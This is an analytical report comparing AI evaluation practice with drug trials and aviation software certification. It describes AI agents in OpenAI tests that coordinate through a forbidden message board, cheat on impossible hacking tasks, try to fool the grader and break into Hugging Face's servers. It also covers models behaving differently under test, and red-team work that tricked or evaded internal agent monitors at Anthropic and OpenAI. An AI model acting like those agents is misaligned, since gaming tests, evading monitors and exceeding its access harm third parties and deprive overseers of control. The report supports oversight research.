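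Anyone who could choose the cheating rule or the budget after seeing early scores could change either result substantially. A drug company gains from checking its trial results repeatedly until the drug seems to work, whereas a developer hoping to show that its model is harmless gains if the evaluator stops trying early. A plan for a dangerous-capability test therefore needs to set a minimum effort for the evaluator as well as a pass mark.

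Rigid plans would suit some of this work badly. Models cheat in ways nobody listed beforehand, and a red-teamer who ignored an unexpected weakness because it wasn't in the protocol would be doing a poor job. Kalkar and colleagues' rule of labelling exploratory findings handles this reasonably well, since it leaves evaluators free to explore and lets readers see which results were unplanned.

### Redaction, delay and silent withdrawal

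OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts let testers use their work for research and publication if they first submit it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". Confidential information includes the outputs of any model or version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and anything the tester discovered by using it. If a tester found a flaw in an early version that OpenAI never released, the finding could stay confidential even after the final version launched.

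OpenAI says its review is meant to protect confidential information and check facts, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. But the excerpts set no deadline for a decision and do not limit refusals to those two grounds. As written, these terms are closer to Betty Dong's contract than to what most medical schools would sign today.

The publicly known edits have been modest. METR (2025) disclosed one in its review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to a recommendation. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference, which it did. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence of whether the outside review had changed anything.

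METR got better terms in early 2026 for a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft only a week before publication. They could still redact their own non-public information, and METR disclosed a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and said its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such decisions.

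Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also leave the pilot without any public notice. This recreates the problem that trial registers exist to solve, because readers can't tell whether any companies besides the four in the report joined the pilot and then left.

Proposals for longer-term arrangements are stricter. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, which would make it harder to delay bad news indefinitely. Kalkar and colleagues would give companies a chance to respond to the findings and fix problems, but unresolved disputes would stay in the record. The full report would go only to the company, the oversight body and, where the problems needed fixing, a regulator or court.

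Some secrecy is legitimate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, recommends openness by default but makes exceptions for working jailbreaks, weapons-related questions and most of any test set that developers could train on. None of these exceptions protects a developer from embarrassment, and the post lets the evaluator decide what to withhold.

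### The Hugging Face investigation and the dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they were not supposed to have and roughly 700 joined the attack.

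OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR could describe these terms, and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged worrying, while drafting and editing the report, that developers might stop inviting investigators in, but it stood by its findings.

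In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and supplied data on only one week. METR was slightly less critical in its own account, reporting that the agreed period was 18 days, although nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven, and that OpenAI twice invited the team back and gave it more data. The choice of dates still mattered because, according to Blumenthal, other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently by OpenAI agents that had been coordinating there for weeks. An accurate report on a period chosen by the developer can still miss most of the problem.

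The next dispute concerned OpenAI's own staff. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI responded publicly.

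ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further detail. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

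The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Only Korbak has tied his dismissal to METR, and neither side has published the messages. He could have been authorised to talk to METR and still have shared something he shouldn't have. OpenAI could equally have enforced a vague rule against people whose views it found inconvenient. Either way, employees who deal with evaluators now have a reason to tell them less. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three researchers feared this "chilling" effect. A written list of what staff may discuss with an evaluator, agreed before the work starts, would protect both the company's secrets and the people answering questions.

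### Trial rules that AI evaluation lacks

Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had the full list. AI evaluation appears to have no such list, public or otherwise. Each developer or evaluator knows about the outside tests it was involved in. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers, but an evaluation that never led to a report would not appear there. Of the eight American laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues tabulated in October 2026, one, California's AB 1405, creates a register of auditors, but none is described as creating a register of evaluations.

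Evaluators can still register individual studies in advance on the registers that other researchers use, as the team behind the laboratory trial with 153 novices did. Nothing requires evaluators or developers to do so. Medical journals could refuse to publish unregistered work, but AI evaluation has no equivalent because developers publish their own system cards.

AI developers also seem to have no counterpart to the data monitoring committee, which would be a group of outsiders who see results while a model is still in training and could advise the company to stop. The closest is Charnock and colleagues' proposal for continuous assessments, in which evaluators would take serious concerns to the developer's board.

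A register of AI evaluations would have to protect unreleased models and secret test questions. US law already similarly lets registry entries for medical devices stay hidden until the device reaches the market. An AI entry could list the evaluator, the developer, the date and the general subject, plus a cryptographic fingerprint of the full plan. When the evaluator later released the plan, anyone could check it against the fingerprint. If no report followed within, say, six months of the model's release, the entry would show that one was missing.

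## Separate verification of aircraft software and layered checks on AI

A drug trial can estimate how often a treatment fails, but nobody can run aircraft software long enough to do the same. The usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is no more than one in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours of testing would take a single computer about 114,000 years. Engineers also have no agreed way to calculate how often design errors will cause failures, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*. Regulators therefore look at how a company wrote and checked its software as well as the test results.

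The main guidance for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the EU regulator, EASA, advises companies using DO-178C to meet every objective for the level assigned to their software. That level depends on the worst thing that could happen if the software failed.

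| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

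These counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the same figures for Levels A to D. Some published counts in the last column are three lower at each of those levels, but the pattern is the same. Level B has seven more objectives than Level C, but 13 more objectives that need independence. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US regulator, lists the 13. Ten are checks on requirements, design, code, data files and the finished program, and three concern how thoroughly the tests exercised the code.

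### One requirement, step by step

Thrust reversers redirect an engine's airflow forwards to slow an airliner after landing. If one deployed in flight, the aircraft could crash, so software that could cause this would be Level A. A simplified requirement for it would pass through these steps:

| Step | What it produces | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | "Allow deployment only after both main landing-gear legs have carried weight for 0.2 seconds" | One engineer writes it, and another checks it against the needs of the whole aircraft |
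| Design | "Both sensors must read 'loaded' for ten cycles of 20 milliseconds in a row" | A designer writes it, and someone else checks it against the high-level requirement |
| Code | A few lines that carry out the design | A programmer writes them, and someone else, who could be the designer, checks them |
| Tests of the detailed design | Sensor readings and the correct response to each | Anyone except the programmer |
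| Tests of the high-level requirement | Simulated landings | Anyone, including the designer or programmer |
| Review of the tests | Evidence that they exercised all the code | Someone other than the author of the tests |
| Quality assurance | Evidence that everyone followed the plan | Staff whom the engineering managers cannot overrule |

The rules on who may write the tests come from LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, which summarises official supporting guidance to DO-178C. They are meant to stop one misreading from affecting both the software and its tests. A programmer who misread "both legs" as "either leg" would probably repeat the mistake in the test, and the code would pass.

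The review of the tests also gets stricter with the level. At Level B, the tests must make each decision in the code come out both true and false. Two cases could do that here, one with both legs loaded and one with neither. Code that wrongly accepts just one loaded leg would pass both. At Level A, the tests must also show that each sensor can change the outcome by itself, so they must include a landing on one leg, which exposes the error.

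Where DO-178C requires independence, someone other than the developer must check the work, but that person can work for the same company and have the same boss. According to LDRA, which sells such tools, a suitable tool can replace the second person if its check is equivalent. The company then has to show that the tool works. *FTP1041* (2024), a paper from an industry user group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, concludes that for the two most demanding classes of tool, the tool's developer should not write the cases used to check it.

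IEEE 1012, a general engineering standard for verification, defines independence more strictly and divides it into three parts. Technical independence means the checkers did not work on the product and form their own view of the problem. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organisation, decide what to examine and can report problems without the developer's permission. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget. The standard also describes weaker arrangements. One of the weakest is "embedded" verification, in which the checkers come from the development organisation, unlike embedded AI evaluators, who come from outside the developer.

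NASA applies a stricter form of independence to its most important missions. It set up an independent verification programme in West Virginia in 1993, partly in response to the Challenger disaster. The agency's safety office oversees and funds the programme, so a mission manager cannot cut the budget of the people checking the mission's software. Those people all still work for NASA or its contractors.

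An AI developer could adopt DO-178C's version of independence tomorrow. It would only have to ensure that the person who wrote a dangerous-capability test was not also the one who checked its scoring. This would catch slips and misreadings, but it would do little about a launch date that both colleagues want to meet. (Aircraft makers' own staff even make some approval findings on the regulator's behalf.)

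### Why separate checkers make the same mistakes

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. The computer would run all the versions and use the majority result, a method called N-version programming. It works best if the versions fail independently, so that two of them rarely go wrong on the same input.

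*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent.

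Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether failures are statistically independent, which the most optimistic reliability claims assumed. Butler and Finelli added in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify that assumption at the very low failure rates aviation needs.

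The same arithmetic applies to two people checking one piece of work. If each misses a share *p* of the faults, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then

share missed by both = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of faults. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 faults, adding the second checker reduces the number missed from 100 to 10 if the errors are independent, but only to 55 if they are correlated.

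Checkers can miss the same faults without talking to each other. Suppose 818 of the 1,000 faults are so obvious that everyone finds them, and the other 182 are subtle enough that any checker has a 55 per cent chance of missing each one. Two checkers working separately would each miss about 100 faults, and about 55 of those would be the same (0.55 × 0.55 × 182). Eckhardt and Lee argued in 1985 that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

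A less accurate second checker can be more useful than a better one that shares the first checker's blind spots. If the first checker misses 10 per cent of faults and the second misses 30 per cent, but independently of the first, only 3 per cent get past both. If both miss 10 per cent, but their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent get past both.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI programmers. The study used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous, and they affected programs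 from different vendors and in different languages.

Majority voting still reduced failures considerably. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times, and 68 per cent of all possible groups of three never failed. If failures had been fully independent, a group of three would have failed less than once on average. A second check is worth having even when errors are correlated, but multiplying the error rates greatly exaggerates its value.

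### Evaluators who think alike

AI evaluators can make the same mistakes for many reasons. Two evaluators that use the same benchmark inherit its faulty questions, such as those Epoch AI had to correct in FrontierMath. Two evaluators that grade answers with the same AI model also share its biases. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that switching to another company's model would reduce this problem but not remove it.

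Evaluators can also fail together because of the model they are testing. A flight-control program behaves the same whether or not an engineer is testing it, but an AI model that recognises tests may behave well for every evaluator and differently in real use. Three reports that find no problems could then provide little more evidence than one, even if the evaluators worked independently.

A shared outlook is harder to detect. Frontier evaluation is a small field whose members move between the same few organisations, read the same papers and often worry about the same dangers. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues has contributors from more than 20 organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Such cooperation helps these evaluators agree on standards, but if they later reach the same verdict on a model, that is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never met.

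Kalkar and colleagues argue that the field is already too narrow. Plans for independent verification organizations mostly concern catastrophic risks and the models themselves, and tests concentrate on what text models can do. Evaluators pay less attention to how people use AI systems at work or school and how that use affects them. Someone who has spent five years testing whether models can help make weapons may not think to ask whether an AI tutor gives in to confident children. A schoolteacher would be worse at judging the weapons question but would at least make different errors.

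No one seems to have measured how far AI evaluators' errors overlap. Researchers could do so by planting known faults in models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but not look at its weights or training data, did not. With many such models, researchers could record which faults each evaluator missed and calculate the correlation between evaluators' errors. The result would apply only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

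Until someone does this, developers and funders can at least choose evaluators who work in different ways. One might examine the model's internals and another study ordinary people using it. Hiring a second group to run similar automated tests would produce more data but probably add less than a different method would.

### Internal audit as a first layer

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check whether an organisation's controls work and report directly to its board. They differ from the team that tests the models. If a developer's policy is to run its biology tests on the final version of each model before launch, the testing team runs the tests, and an internal auditor checks the dates and version numbers to see whether the team followed the policy.

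Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work internal auditors could do into three levels. Model audits check, for example, whether dangerous-capability tests reflect a model's real behaviour. They give the most direct evidence about danger but need scarce experts, can delay a launch and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems check, for example, who can copy the model's weights and whether monitoring detects misuse. Governance audits examine who can approve a launch or override a safety objection. The last two stay valid for longer and need less specialised knowledge of AI. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide controls at frontier developers.

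According to Rapita Systems, quality-assurance staff working under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, should not report to engineering managers and must have the authority to get problems fixed. An AI developer's internal auditors would need similar independence from the people running the launch. Gomez and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Schuett, warn that this may be difficult in a fast-moving company led by its founder.

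An in-house audit team can safely see more confidential information than an outside firm, but it raises more doubts about independence. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The specialists could work on less sensitive material while employees handled the rest. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management, and an internal audit team could provide that assurance.

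Internal auditors share their colleagues' assumptions and often own company stock too, so they are likely to miss problems that the rest of the company overlooks. But they can read records that outsiders never see. An outside evaluator with ten days and a questionnaire might miss a skipped test that an internal auditor would find in an hour. The outsider might, however, question a threshold that everyone inside the company takes for granted. The two layers therefore complement each other, provided that the outsider does more than review the internal team's report, since an evaluator who relies on that report will repeat any errors in it.

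### What an AI Assurance Level measures

AI Assurance Levels, the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed for confidence in an audit, look a little like the levels in DO-178C.

| Level | What the auditors do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess one AI system | Best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
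| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Examine enough to rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The hypothetical evaluator with 30 hacking puzzles and eight days of access would reach AAL-1 at best. The model's score on the puzzles would not change this, because the level describes the audit and not its result. A company could receive a damning AAL-2 report, so a developer that advertised "AAL-2" as a safety rating would be misusing the scale.

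In aviation, the level depends on the possible harm and determines how much checking the company must do. Flight-control software is Level A regardless of how well it performs in tests. An AI Assurance Level describes only the checking. In theory, a harmless chatbot could receive an AAL-4 audit while a model capable of helping to make a biological weapon received only an AAL-1 audit. The order of the levels could also confuse people who know both systems, since aviation starts with its most demanding level and the AI scale ends with it.

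AI therefore still needs a rule that requires stronger audits for more dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues make a start by recommending AAL-2 for the developers closest to the state of the art. Using a developer's position in the field as a stand-in for danger is reasonable, though a slightly older model with weak safeguards could be more dangerous than the newest one.

Aviation's A-to-E scale would be difficult to copy because a general-purpose model has no single worst failure. Aircraft makers know which program controls the thrust reversers and which one plays films, but the same AI model can draft emails and screen job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that only the second use might call for an independent evaluation. On that view, severity levels should apply to particular uses. The developer of the underlying model would still need its own level for dangers such as cyberattacks,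 which can arise wherever someone has access to the model.

In his analysis of lower aviation levels, Rushby warns that an argument for safety tends to be only as strong as its weakest piece of evidence, so regulators who relax the standard of evidence should relax it fairly evenly. This applies to AI audits too, because if an evaluator tests a model thoroughly but takes the company's word that it will release that version, how confident a reader can be depends mostly on the company's word.

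### Requirements that someone can check

Every step in the thrust-reverser example compares one piece of work with a written requirement. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C and found that it relies on correct system requirements and a separate assessment of what could make the aircraft unsafe, both of which come from outside the software process. They also found that the guidance seldom explains why a given set of objectives is sufficient. Engineers trust the guidance largely because of its record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had been traced to faulty requirements.

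In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in gusty wind, and its left wheels touched down about nine seconds after its right ones. The software held back the thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs carried weight, as its requirement specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The crew's decisions and the weather played a large part, but the requirement also contributed, and checking the code against it would not have revealed that.

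General-purpose AI models mostly lack requirements of this kind. DO-178C requires developers to trace every piece of source code to a requirement and every requirement to code. A model's weights come from training, and no engineer can identify which ones carry out a particular instruction. Developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but these are closer to statements of values than to requirements a second engineer could mark as met or not met.

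Some of these aims could be made precise enough to check. Anthropic's aim of consistent behaviour in and out of tests might become a requirement that, on a specified set of 1,000 coding tasks, telling the model it is being tested changes its rate of forbidden shortcuts by no more than one percentage point. Two evaluators could then reach comparable results. The results would still depend on who chose the tasks and defined a shortcut, and the model could meet the requirement while failing on every other kind of work.

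Vague requirements can also cause shared errors. Many of the AI-written programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment failed together where the specification was hard to interpret. If a developer's threshold refers to "meaningful" help with an attack, evaluators with similar backgrounds may all misread it in the same way. If they interpret it differently, their disagreement at least shows that the wording needs to be clearer.

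Requirements are easier to write for a company's procedures and for specific products. An auditor can check compliance with a rule that two named people must approve any copy of a model's weights. The hypothetical maths tutor could be required to correct at least 98 per cent of wrong answers in a fixed set of conversations, including when the pupil sounds certain. One person could write the conversations, another could check them against the school curriculum, and a third could grade the replies.

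Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a named version, purpose and group of users, and require a new review when the underlying model changes. They acknowledge that US states and the federal government have not yet agreed on common criteria. For general-purpose models, even a good list of requirements would omit uses nobody had thought of, so evaluators would still need time to explore the models without following a list.

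## Delegated certification in aviation and outside evaluators inside AI companies

When a US regulator approves a new airliner, many of the engineers who judge on its behalf whether the design meets the rules work for the manufacturer. This is called delegated certification. In 2026 some AI developers tried nearly the reverse, letting employees of other organisations work on their premises to examine how they test and monitor their models. Both arrangements put the reviewer close to the information, but risk the reviewer coming to share the company's interests.

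### How the FAA delegates its work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on private engineers for decades. Under its older system, it appointed individual engineers who were on a manufacturer's payroll but dealt directly with FAA specialists. In 2005 it introduced the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a company instead of a person. The company sets up a unit, chooses its members under FAA-approved procedures, and pays and manages them. An FAA team supervises the unit as a whole.

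A manufacturer seeking approval for a new aircraft model divides the work into certification plans. Each plan covers part of the aircraft and explains how the company will show that that part meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to keep and which to delegate. On a delegated plan, one company engineer prepares the analysis and another, acting for the FAA, approves it. The FAA still issues the type certificate, which approves the whole design.

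The FAA delegates certification work because it has too few people and because the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design best. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. At the time, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in the company's ODA unit.

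In principle, delegation lets the regulator's few specialists concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous, but they depend heavily on the manufacturer to tell them which parts those are.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down again. The original version worked only at high speed and only when readings of both the wing's angle to the airflow and the force on the aircraft were unusual. It could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

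In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could start again after the pilots corrected it.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told investigators that they did not. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots had never heard of it. In a 2021 settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. A jury later acquitted the only one of them to stand trial.

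Boeing also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the outcome "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found in its final report on the aircraft (2020) that Boeing never told the FAA about this result, even though some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of it.

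In October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea and killed 189 people. In March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157. US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months.

Boeing had some warning from an internal survey of its delegates in November 2016, in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021, after both crashes, the FAA interviewed 32 unit members, and about a third described pressure or interference. That sample is very small, but it doesn't suggest that the problem had gone away.

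Delegation only partly explains why the FAA missed the flaw in MCAS. The agency's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed, but the agency failed to connect that knowledge with the decisions its engineers and training officials were making. Nobody can say whether FAA engineers would have caught the flaw if they had kept the work, because they might have accepted the same four-second assumption.

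### What the 96 per cent figure counts

Critics of delegation often say that Boeing certified 96 per cent of its own work. The New York Times published that figure in July 2019, citing an FAA official. The figure was for 2018, the year after the FAA approved the first MAX. The official reports give other figures, which measure different things.

| Source | What it counted | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|
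| Government Accountability Office, 2004 | Certification activities by all the FAA's private designees, across the industry | More than 90% |
| Transportation Department inspector general, 2015 | Design decisions that one unnamed manufacturer approved on its own aircraft | About 90% |
| The same office's review of the MAX | Certification plans delegated to Boeing by November 2016 | 79 of 91, or 87% |

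The 87 per cent figure is the best one for the MAX because it concerns that aircraft and has a clear denominator. The share grew during the project as the FAA delegated more plans.

These percentages don't measure danger, because a plan for cabin fittings counts as much as a plan for flight controls. Delegating 10 per cent of the plans could have been more dangerous than delegating 95 per cent, depending on which plans the FAA chose. The delegation mattered because it included the safety assessment covering MCAS, and that assessment described an earlier, weaker version of the system.

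AI developers' figures for their own monitoring can mislead in the same way. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agents' traffic. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July.

### The 2020 reform and delegation since then

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each new member of a company's unit individually and give members FAA advisers they can consult. Companies face penalties for pressuring unit members. Manufacturers have to disclose systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input, as MCAS did. Before delegating work on critical design features, the FAA also has to check the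 manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference and retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. Employees can still depend on the company for their salary even when they can report directly to the regulator.

Delegation to Boeing has since grown again. The FAA had stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates, the final approvals for individual aircraft, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, and at the end of September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of those certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors working alternate weeks. Comparing how often each group finds defects could give the FAA a rough check on its delegates,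 much as the engineering colleges checked pollution auditors in Gujarat.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

Embedded assessment gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The first such assessment at a frontier developer was small. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its researchers, David Rein, had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its internal AI agents. These agents write code and run experiments for the company, so an agent pursuing its own aims could do serious damage before its release as a product. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the systems and made staff available to answer questions.

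Rein found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. Some agent activity escaped the monitors, and he could reliably trick them. Anthropic fixed one of the gaps within 24 hours. Rein suspected that roughly 5 to 20 other basic flaws remained. He still expected the monitoring to catch a badly misaligned model eventually, probably within days or weeks, because such a model would make repeated attempts. The chance of catching any single attempt was much lower.

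Rein also tested whether the models could exploit such flaws. He gave them 32 ideas for getting round Anthropic's controls, half of them good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model got 19 right, or 59 per cent, which it could easily have done by guessing. A human specialist got about 90 per cent right on a sample of 12. Rein acknowledged that much of his confidence in the monitoring therefore depended on the agents not knowing how it worked. That confidence becomes less justified as models improve or learn more about the company's code.

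An outsider sending questions to a finished model could have found almost none of this. One flaw depended on how Anthropic's systems labelled traffic, which METR considered very hard to guess without knowing the company's infrastructure. METR concluded that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage risk.

The exercise was also narrow. One person examined a subset of the systems once, and METR's published account doesn't describe any test of whether staff reviewed the monitors' warnings promptly. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some METR staff saw a redacted version. The public got a short notice in March and fuller extracts in May.

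### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation at OpenAI was a response to an accident. In July, OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be broken into that way.

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research reconstructed what happened next. Agents stuck on impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages through a shared internal system. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answer to any exercise. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a grader to check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the grading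 worked. OpenAI had not turned on any check for cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

METR planned to spend two days on the premises but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The extra time helped it get a more complete set of transcripts. At first, it had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check whether these were complete, METR tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. It estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

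OpenAI also gave METR about 1.2 million entries from the message board, and nine of its researchers answered questions at some length. But METR could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, which OpenAI had closed off after the attack, or look directly at data on OpenAI's infrastructure. The seven agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. The Decoder reported that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar cases.

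The investigation also had a self-review problem. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had AI agents analyse them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its write-up did not make clear that an agent's conduct was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, though it saw no sign of this. Using another company's model would have reduced the conflict, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

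*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a third exercise, which overlapped with these visits. From 21 July to 11 August, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research tested how much of OpenAI's agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could disable the monitoring. They could read OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found a number of new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The report covers the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was changing the system while they worked.

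### How long, when and who hears about it

Charnock and colleagues use the early pilots to set out the choices that a developer and an evaluator should settle before work begins. They recommend continuous assessment, mainly because internal systems change fast. A fixed evaluation period is easier to staff and budget for, but evaluators with a deadline may not pursue an unexpected lead. A flexible period lasts until they finish the agreed tests, which gives them time to rerun a doubtful result but can lead to arguments about when to stop. Neither would catch changes made after the evaluation ends.

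MCAS went wrong partly because the FAA's engineers had an assessment of a version that Boeing had replaced. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping at least two resident inspectors at every US plant.

Where continuous access isn't feasible, the timing of visits matters. A developer that controls the timing may invite evaluators when it expects favorable results. Regular visits remove that choice but give staff time to prepare. Visits triggered by an event, such as a more capable model or a failed safeguard, focus scrutiny where it is most useful, but evaluators usually must rely on the developer to report the event. Unannounced visits best show ordinary working conditions but are the hardest to arrange, because someone still has to provide secure laptops, supervision and staff to interview.

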